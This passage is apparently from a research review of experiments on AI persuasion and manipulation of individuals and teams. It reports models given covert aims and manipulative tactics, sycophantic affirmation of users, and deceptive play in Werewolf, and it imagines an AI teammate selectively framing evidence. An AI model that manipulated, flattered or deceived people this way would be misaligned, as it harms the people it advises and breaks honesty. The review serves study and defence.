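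Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 percentage points, which is more than the 3.19 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computation.

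The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. They trained a second model on past conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the most promising. This added 2.32 percentage points for openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested this way, became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A company could therefore build a persuasive teammate without the most advanced model. The method added only about 0.6 percentage points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much.

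The instructions given to the models also affected how much they persuaded people. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 pp, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 pp. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

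This is some evidence against the idea that greater social capability will make models more persuasive, because both techniques depend heavily on social skill. But the models may have been bad at them, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which leaves little time to build rapport compared with the months that colleagues have.

### The cost in accuracy

Whatever made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of their claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

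The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a version of Llama to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model instructed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training in the 2025 experiments would shift opinion by 15.9 percentage points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start, with nearly 30% of its claims being false.

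This could affect a team even if its AI has no covert goal. If the product manager asks the AI for the strongest possible case for launching on Monday, it may give the team more figures than it would in a neutral summary of the test logs, and a larger share of them may be wrong. Some would probably be made up, even though she asked only for advocacy.

### Whether personalisation helps

Personalisation, fitting a message to the individual who receives it, increased persuasion by an average of only 0.43 percentage points in the 2025 experiments, although many researchers had expected it to be AI's main advantage. The experimenters gave models a participant's initial opinion and her explanation of it. They also trained models on such information together with details such as age and party affiliation. No method added more than 1 percentage point.

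Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had reported what looked like a much larger benefit. In their experiment, 900 participants held short debates on US political and social questions with either each other or GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them. (If the odds had been even, this would raise the probability from 50% to about 64%.) When GPT-4 also lacked the details, the odds were 21.9% higher than against a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

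Comparing GPT-4 with personal details to GPT-4 without them shows what personalisation adds. The original article described this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so personalisation may have helped a great deal in these debates or not at all.

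In one study from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), participants compared pairs of short iPhone adverts that an OpenAI model had written for opposite personality types, such as extraverts and introverts. Participants who were more extraverted found the advert for extraverts more effective. Results were similar for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Participants were judging which advert worked better on them, and people may prefer an advert that doesn't change what they think or buy.

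In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defended an earlier experiment in which demographic details had not made a model's political messages more persuasive. They agreed with their critics that this did not prove personalisation useless, and expected other experiments to find some benefit.

The 2025 experiments are the best evidence on conversation because they were large enough to detect an effect of less than 1 percentage point. The small effect they found is plausible, since even a model that starts with no information about someone can respond to what she writes, so knowing her age and party may add little. An AI teammate would know more useful things about the designer in the launch case, such as which arguments changed her mind last time and whose opinion she trusts. None of these experiments gave a model that kind of history with a person.

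### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

It is hard to tell whether someone who changes her mind about a political issue is better informed as a result. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, avoided this problem by using a quiz. Each participant answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. In two of the three groups, participants chatted with a persuader, either a person who earned money for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

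People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, it fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, so it had a larger effect on accuracy in both directions. It lowered accuracy more than it raised it, partly because people who already get 70% right have more room to get worse than to improve.

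This advantage did not hold for every model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers. Claude used words like "completely" and "definitely" more often than people did, and Liu and colleagues attribute part of its success to this air of certainty. In the 2026 experiments, however, the models used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for this did not reduce their lead.

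Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question, but it shrank by about 1 point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Nearly all of the decline occurred when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Some participants remained at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. They followed Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

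People seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable, which is encouraging for teams that work with an AI for months. Participants may also have grown tired of Claude's repetitive phrasing. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and learning was easy because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, often on questions that people could answer by themselves. An AI teammate that misled its colleagues only rarely would give them far fewer chances to learn that it was unreliable.

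### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people from the three experiments on political opinions rated the same statements again in September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

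The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the effect of 1.9 pp is small (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). But it helps answer a common objection to such experiments, that participants only say what they think the researchers want to hear, because few people would still be doing that half a year later. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months. By then, whether they had talked to the AI, a canvasser or neither no longer made a detectable difference.

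The decay would matter a great deal if the AI were trying to change a team's general attitude to risk. It would matter much less in the launch case, because the five people would decide on Thursday, soon after reading the AI's arguments, and changing their minds in the spring would not undo the launch.

### From strangers to colleagues

Participants in these experiments were paid to converse by text, mostly about politics, with persuaders they did not know. Several differences would probably make an AI teammate more influential than these results suggest. The experiments held participants' attention for 10 or 15 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues think that getting this much attention outside a survey is perhaps the greatest obstacle to political persuasion by AI. At work, reading the AI's analysis is part of the job. Liu and colleagues also warned participants that their partner's advice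 might not be helpful, whereas people at work normally assume that a teammate's advice is meant to help. An AI teammate can also return to the subject every day, although nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations prevent the effect from fading.

In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The designer knows the app well, so she should be harder to persuade about its design, but she has not read the test logs and may be as easy to persuade about them as any participant in the study.

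Telling people they are talking to an AI would probably not protect them much. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the adverts to suit particular personalities, but they still preferred the adverts that matched their own. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought it was human, although they may have guessed it was an AI because its arguments were good.

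Other differences would weaken the effect. Survey participants can change their minds anonymously, but the designer may have argued against the launch in front of her colleagues and be reluctant to back down. A mistake would also have consequences for her, so she has a reason to check the log. The human persuaders in the experiments were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. An engineer who has worked with the designer for five years might persuade her in one sentence that the app isn't ready.

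The AI's greatest advantage, the amount of information it can present, also depends on the setting. It would keep that advantage in a shared document or a long chat, where it can answer every objection with a page of figures faster than anyone else can type a reply. In a spoken meeting of six, it would have to take turns and would have little chance to present 37 claims.

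## Experiments on hidden aims and manipulative tactics

In most experiments on political persuasion, the AI argues for one side and the participant can tell which. An AI teammate with a covert goal would look like a helpful adviser. Several research groups have studied this by giving a model a hidden aim and measuring what the people it advised went on to believe or choose.

### A covert goal in politics, finance and health

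Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, on Gemini 3 Pro, a model from their own company. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and gave each one of three kinds of decision. Some considered a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. Some divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one. Others chose between two health supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects.

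For each kind of decision, the researchers randomly split participants into three groups of similar size. One group talked to a model instructed to pursue a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, using specific manipulative tactics. The second talked to a model that also had a covert goal but was not instructed to use the tactics and was told not to deceive or make things up. The third read six cards that also favoured one side.

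Participants rated their position from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and the researchers turned the ratings into two yes-or-no measures. Participants who began on the opposite side of 50 from the AI or the cards had "flipped" if they ended on the other side. Those who began on the same side, or at exactly 50, had "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. These measures are easy to compare across topics, but the flip measure counts a move from 49 to 51 the same as one from 10 to 90.

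The study also gave participants what they believed was a chance to spend real money. In the policy task, Americans could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance task, they could keep an extra $1 or invest it in the portfolio they had just chosen, where it might double or halve. In the health task, they could exchange part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they preferred. Participants in other countries were offered sums in pounds or rupees. The researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

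The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, based on the study's counts.

| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI with a covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Policy: donated | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49 | 42 | 17 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65 | 62 | 35 |
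| Finance: invested the bonus | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59 | 50 | 58 |
| Health: belief flipped | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In the policy task, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. The difference in donations could be due to chance. But more people agreed to sign a petition after talking to the AI (40% and 39% for the two versions) than after the cards (34%).

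The model had its largest effects in finance. When it was instructed to manipulate, the odds that a participant's belief would strengthen were 4.8 times as high as with the cards, compared with 3.5 times as high when it had only a covert goal. The difference between the two versions was significant here. More people also invested their bonus, but this is weaker evidence of the AI's influence than it looks, because they invested in whichever portfolio they had ended up with, even if the AI had argued against it. Talking about the funds may have just made them more confident.

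In the health task, the model with only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs (odds ratio 0.73, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have kept the model close to the information in its instructions. Participants did find it less knowledgeable and more repetitive than in the other tasks. The cards were also unusually effective in the health task, perhaps because they were written as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. A company that tested its model only on this task could badly underestimate the model's influence on financial decisions. The launch case does not closely resemble any of the three tasks, so it is hard to say which result would be the best guide.

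Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, their beliefs strengthened less often, but they were more willing to commit money. These comparisons include people who read only the cards, so the differences may reflect how people respond to such studies in general, not just how they respond to an AI.

### What manipulative tactics add

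The researchers had another language model check only the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the participant's own perceptions, and sowing doubt about the information around her. The model being tested used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal.

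Even the lower rate, 8.8% of responses, could affect many conversations. If each response had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, 37% of conversations with five responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). The true share is probably lower, because the tactics are likely to be concentrated in some conversations. The covert goal seems to cause much of this behaviour. In separate conversations with simulated participants, the model used tactics in 22.3% of responses when it had a covert goal, but in 1.9% when it was told to help the person decide.

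Yet the version of the model that gave more than three times as many manipulative responses was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs about policy. One possible reason is that the list of tactics omits selective evidence. Both versions argued for one side, and a response that gave only the six findings in favour of a launch would count as non-manipulative unless it also used one of the eight tactics. If people changed their beliefs mainly because the case was one-sided, adding guilt or fear would make little difference.

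The counts are also uncertain. The judging model was right about 95% of clear examples, but on a set of mostly borderline cases it matched the human raters only 57% of the time. In a small further check, experts and lay raters agreed with each other no better than chance.

Manipulative instructions had a larger effect in health, where 55% of participants flipped when the model had them and 41% when it did not. But the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations, and participants also found the model more knowledgeable and helpful when it had the instructions. The instructions may have made the model more persuasive simply by giving it more to say.

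Akbulut and colleagues also found that participants in the policy conversations were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of tests they ran, so some may be due to chance. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. Still, casting doubt on other sources would be a worrying tactic in a team. If the AI persuades the designer that the engineers always exaggerate risks, she will be less likely to ask the people who could correct the AI.

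Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested more directly whether a model needs a list of tactics. They gave 233 participants imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or facing criticism at work. Each had four options, one good and three harmful. A harmful tracker might have a low price but come with a subscription that would take the buyer over budget. Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

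A neutral agent had instructions to act in the user's interest. A manipulative agent had instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same aim and a list of established psychological strategies. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful or a good option.

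| Switch, by type of decision | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| To a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| To the good option, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| To the good option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The researchers measured the differences with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

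h = 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂.

By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. For switches to a harmful option, both manipulative agents differed from the neutral one by between 0.64 and 0.68. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the manipulative and neutral agents in finance, but the reported effect size of 0.68 fits only the figures in the table.)

Adding strategies made almost no difference to how often people switched, but it did affect their ratings of the option the agent was promoting. The effect on ratings, measured against the neutral agent, rose from 0.48 to 0.68 standard deviations in financial decisions but fell from 0.56 to 0.34 in emotional ones. The strategies may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants who had the agent with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked,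 compared with 13.2% for the manipulative agent without them. But each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the two agents.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. However, they also instructed their simpler manipulative agent to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The result therefore suggests that GPT-4o did not need to be taught manipulative tactics, but it does not suggest that a hidden objective causes harm without such tactics.

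### Aims that harm and aims that help

An AI's hidden aim can be harmful or helpful to the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, compared the two kinds. Each of the 1,035 participants chose an everyday question, such as one about a career, money or a relationship, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In four of the six groups, the model had a hidden aim and a random selection of manipulative tactics. Harmful aims included making overwork seem normal and steering the user towards sponsored products. The helpful counterparts were encouraging rest and pointing out cheaper alternatives.

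When the model had a harmful aim, people's beliefs moved about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction. When it had a helpful aim, there was no detectable movement that way, even though the model had the same kinds of tactics available. Shen and colleagues think this is because many participants already agreed with the helpful position. Someone who rates the importance of rest at 90, for example, can move up by only 10 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that harmful aims are inherently more persuasive, but it suggests that manipulative tactics alone do not move people much.

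The paper also compares the four groups that had a hidden aim with the two that did not, and reports average shifts of 5.83 and 1.44 points. This difference is small (0.20 standard deviations) and may be even smaller, because the four groups were about equal in size and the mean of their separately reported averages is about 4.2 points, not 5.83. The difference would then be 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. The much larger effect of harmful aims does not depend on the combined figure.

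Giving the model participants' personal details and personality scores made no significant difference (10.4 points with them and 9.7 without, for harmful aims), which fits the small effect of personalisation in the political experiments. The researchers also repeated the study with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Beliefs changed by 15.8 points on average, almost the same as with GPT-4o. However, this average counts movement in every direction and includes people whose AI had no hidden aim, so it is weak evidence that the manipulation was equally effective.

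Shen and colleagues found, as the Google DeepMind study had, that manipulative language was a poor predictor of influence. Existing methods for detecting manipulation correlated poorly with how much people's beliefs changed. Language models predicted the change better when given the conversation and the person's initial belief, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46.

### Flattery without a covert goal

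An AI without a covert goal can still distort people's judgement by telling them that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 widely used models did this. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

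The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being the person in such a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

Participants who received affirming replies to the imagined conflicts felt 62% more "in the right" in one experiment and 43% more in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where participants felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, possibly because they already had firmer views. These percentages compare replies that support the user with replies that do not, so part of the difference may come from criticism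 making people more willing to apologise rather than flattery making them less willing.

Participants also trusted sycophantic models more, rated their answers more highly and were more willing to use them again. If developers train models on such ratings, they may reinforce the behaviour, as Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users. Neither making the tone more neutral nor labelling the advice as AI-generated significantly reduced the effect on people's judgement.

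Stanford University (2026) reports that participants could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, and that the models rarely said outright that a user was right. When one user described pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports an exploratory analysis in which sycophantic replies mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often, which may explain the effect on apologies.

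Suppose the product manager in the launch case privately complains to the AI that the designer is being obstructive. A sycophantic AI might praise his commitment to the deadline and leave out her reasons for wanting more tests. This could make him less willing to listen to her on Thursday, even if the AI did not favour a launch. It might also reassure the designer in the same way, leaving both more certain and less inclined to compromise. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments shared an adviser with the person they had quarrelled with.

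In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* responding to the study, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish a causal link between how developers train models and how people behave. In a passage quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Meng describes sycophancy as a predictable by-product of training signals from users. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers concede that no single human baseline is ideal, because people treat AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor or an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. This concession affects the claim that models are more sycophantic than people, but not the experiments, which randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of AI reply.

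### From small stakes to harm at work

Akbulut and colleagues defend their use of low stakes by arguing that causing participants real harm would be unethical, and that small harms to individuals could amount to a large harm to society. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that people would be as easy to influence when more is at stake and they have more reason to check. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that they may have underestimated manipulation in medical, financial or political crises because they avoided dangerous topics. It is unclear which effect is larger without experiments that vary the stakes.

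The invented options also make harm difficult to judge. Someone who chooses a riskier fund or a stronger supplement has not necessarily chosen badly, so a change of preference in the Google DeepMind study is not evidence of harm. Sabour and colleagues come closer to measuring harm by including options that were clearly worse for the imagined user, although the choices had no real consequences for participants. Participants also had little independent knowledge of the invented products. In the policy task, they could not leave the browser window to look up the campaign group, whereas a team can open its own test log.

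Researchers also chose the hidden aims, so these experiments cannot show how often an AI at work would have one. They estimate what could happen if an operator or an outsider gave it one. However, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics even in the condition where it was not told to. The sycophantic model in the experiment on real conflicts affirmed users about as often as leading commercial products did. The evidence of a present problem is therefore strongest for sycophancy, although it concerns personal conflicts and people's stated intentions, not decisions at work.

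Business advice can be studied more directly through red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to draw bad behaviour out of a model. In one design, two researchers play four types of business decision-maker and hold 40 to 75 conversations with a model that advises them on five organisational decisions. The model is either told to use a tactic, such as selective framing, false urgency, flattery or information overload, or left to persuade in its own way. The researchers then score its accuracy, transparency and respect for the client's autonomy, and whether it exploited emotions or escalated its tactics. Selective framing is the tactic in the launch case and is missing from the Google DeepMind list. These conversations can show what an adviser might write, but not whether a manager would act on it, because researchers play the clients.

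Participants in all of these experiments decided without discussing the AI's advice with colleagues. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. The designer has four human colleagues who might notice what the AI left out. But if they have read the same summary, they might repeat its claims to her, and she could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

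## Experiments with AI members in human teams

A team has more chances than one person to catch an AI's mistakes. Suppose each of the five people in the launch case has a 30% chance of noticing that the AI has left out three findings. If they check independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). But teammates hear one another's opinions before they make up their minds. Once the product manager says he agrees with the AI, an engineer may assume he has checked its claims and agree too. The designer would then have to argue against the AI and both colleagues.

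*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews earlier work in psychology that distinguishes two kinds of conformity. In informational conformity, people follow others because they think the others are probably right. In normative conformity, they follow others to be accepted or to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. Normative conformity is generally weaker when the others are machines. However, an AI teammate could also create normative pressure indirectly, by convincing the human colleagues whose acceptance a person cares about.

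In most of the experiments below, the AI had no aim that conflicted with the team's. The groups usually had three members, who met in a text chat. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) defends this size because a group of four can split into separate conversations and let some members do little, though both problems presumably also occur in a team of six at work.

### Effects on how people talk to each other

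*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team had 18 minutes to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI, a small Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, took part as an ordinary member and could write only a few dozen words at a time.

According to Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the AI talked more than anyone else, but its messages contained the least new information. Students who worked with it responded less to each other than students in all-human teams did, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the conversation, the less valued students felt. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how much the AI talked.

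Graffius, a consultant who promotes his own model of team development, also points out that the AI teams had two humans and the others had three, so a student in an AI team had only one other person to respond to. Some of the effect may have come from having one fewer human teammate rather than from adding an AI. Teams of two students without an AI would have helped to separate these two causes.

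The AI's effect on the teams' decisions is less clear. In a later paper, the researchers write that their single-session experiments show an AI teammate can change a group's moral decisions. But a moral dilemma has no agreed answer, so a changed decision is not necessarily worse, and Graffius notes the lack of strong measures of decision quality.

An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers gave partly different results. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 teams of two students and GPT-4 with 37 teams of three students. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 items, such as matches and a compass, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon or in a cold wilderness. The researchers told GPT-4 to share insights and be friendly. Its messages were about three times as long as the students', contained more words associated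 with leadership and reasoning, and often repeated earlier points.

The students often replied briefly and agreed. They also came to treat the AI as a "secretary", asking it to go over the list again or remind them which items were left. Whoever keeps the record can influence a decision without arguing for anything. In the launch case, if the team asks the AI on Thursday to list the concerns people have raised, a concern it leaves out may never come up again.

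Unlike in the mountain-rescue experiment, students who worked with the AI were no less responsive than students in all-human teams. This difference may be due to the measure of responsiveness, which counted replies to any teammate, including the AI, so a student who ignored the other student and answered the AI would still have scored well. The two experiments also used different models and tasks. Neither result is very secure. Choi and colleagues' tests of word choice are weaker than they look because they treated 2,655 pieces of text from 216 speakers as independent. The paper also does not report whether the AI improved the rankings.

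*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed the language people shared with each other, what they paid attention to, how they understood the task and how cohesive the team was. This happened with both better and worse AI systems. If the AI in the launch case calls failures on older phones "edge cases", its colleagues may start using the term among themselves, and the problem may seem smaller even to someone who never read the AI's analysis.

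### Supportive and contrarian teammates

An AI can also affect a group that does not know it is there. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) recruited 905 people online and placed them in 572 groups of three, each with zero, one or two AI members. They did not tell participants that AI might be involved, and every member appeared in the chat as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Participants did a task alone, discussed it for ten minutes, then repeated it alone. The tasks were a survival ranking, a dilemma about whom a driverless car should protect, and inventing a film plot.

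Some of the AI members were supportive, encouraging teammates and looking for agreement, while others were contrarian, questioning assumptions and raising counterarguments. Each had a 50% chance of writing a message roughly every 25 seconds, which comes to about 12 messages per discussion.

Yan and colleagues told their models to write casually and make occasional mistakes. Participants identified 30.8% of the AI members as AI, but they also thought 27.6% of the humans were AI, so they could barely tell the difference. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, students often recognised the AI by its flat tone and long messages.

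Groups with two people and a contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower than all-human groups on psychological safety, the belief that it is safe to admit a mistake or raise a difficult problem. Two researchers who did not know which groups contained AI also rated their discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. Discussions with a supportive AI scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than those in all-human groups, but psychological safety did not differ significantly. The analysis allowed the effects to differ between tasks, so these figures may describe only one of the three tasks. The effects remained after adjusting for how well each person could spot an AI.

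These comparisons also set groups with two humans against groups with three. But groups with a supportive AI and groups with a contrarian one had the same number of humans, so the difference between them must come from how the AI behaved. That difference may not be due to disagreement itself, because the contrarian models also used more negative and moralising language than people did. The ratings of discussion quality presumably covered the AI's messages too, so a supportive AI could have raised the score without changing how the humans talked.

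The contrarian AI may nevertheless have led to better answers. In the survival task, people who had worked with one improved their own rankings by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. In the other two tasks, no kind of AI member significantly changed individual performance. The survival task has a published expert answer, which a language model may have seen in training, so this advantage might disappear on a new problem.

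A team that chose its AI by how pleasant the meetings were might therefore choose the less useful one. But a contrarian AI could make the designer less willing to mention her doubts, and the team would lose information that only she has. Yan and colleagues measured the quality of people's answers but not whether those answers moved towards the AI's, so their study is better evidence that an AI can change a group's atmosphere than that it can persuade the group.

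### When each member knows something different

Teams exist partly because their members know different things, but they often fail to pool that knowledge. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same four good things about Anna, and each also knows two good things about Ben that the others do not. Everyone starts with four points for Anna and two for Ben, although together they know six for Ben. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups facing one tend to choose wrongly because they talk mostly about what they all know.

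In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three worked on a hiring problem of this kind. Some groups had no help, while in others a language model wrote either to each member privately or to the whole group. The model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and sometimes played devil's advocate, but it did not have the correct answer. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate was 32.6% without the model and 56.5% with it.

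If the three conditions were equal in size, this means 15 of 46 groups without help and 52 of 92 with it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference would be 7 to 41 percentage points, so the benefit could be small or very large. Groups with the model also exchanged more messages expressing agreement, so part of the gain may have come from more groups reaching any agreement, rather than from better reasoning.

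In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Each group had either no facilitator, a single message asking members to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o got the least active members to take part more, and groups shared more information as a result. But neither the human nor the AI facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice. The paper attributes this to groups still not sharing enough information to reveal the best city.

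The devil's advocate may explain the difference between the two studies, since a group that has already settled on the wrong answer probably needs a reason to doubt it as well as more facts. The groups in the second study were also larger, with about five members on average, and the problem may have been harder. Until someone tests both kinds of facilitation on the same task, it is unclear whether an AI facilitator reliably improves decisions.

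A facilitator can influence a group without expressing an opinion, because it helps decide who speaks and what the group remembers. The models in these experiments were trying to get everyone to share what they knew. An AI with a covert goal could use the same role to encourage only the people who favour a launch, or to play devil's advocate only against the designer. This would be hardest to notice if the AI wrote to each member privately, since no one would see how it treated the others.

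### Members who argue and members who accommodate

Research on human groups is divided on whether the members who argue most forcefully have the most influence. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts work by Brandts and colleagues, who emphasise people with many channels for broadcasting their views, with work by Corazzini and colleagues, who argue that influence can also come from listening to many others and combining what they say.

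He et al. tested whether being accommodating or being persuasive helps language models more. They first gave the models a questionnaire about situations such as negotiating or speaking in public, and scored their answers on a scale from accommodating to persuasive. The models then played Werewolf, a social deduction game in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves remove one player each night, and each day everyone votes to eliminate a suspect.

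When roles were assigned at random, the more accommodating models won 54% to 57% of their games, and the more persuasive ones won 40% to 51%. The accommodating models were also better at working out other players' roles. He et al. suggest that accommodating players learn more from others, while forceful ones attract suspicion.

Being accommodating was just as useful for deception. When the researchers assigned the roles themselves, teams of accommodating werewolves won 45% of their games, and teams of persuasive ones won 10%. Each figure comes from two sets of 20 games. Being agreeable seems to have helped the werewolves avoid notice, which is a reason to look for manipulation in agreeable AI teammates as well as in those that argue hard.

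The evidence that the questionnaire score caused these differences is weak. All of the models scored between 86.0 and 94.6, so even the accommodating ones were near the persuasive end of the scale. The models also differed in general ability, which could affect both their answers and their play. As with CICERO, winning does not necessarily show influence, because a werewolf can win by staying quiet while the villagers accuse each other.

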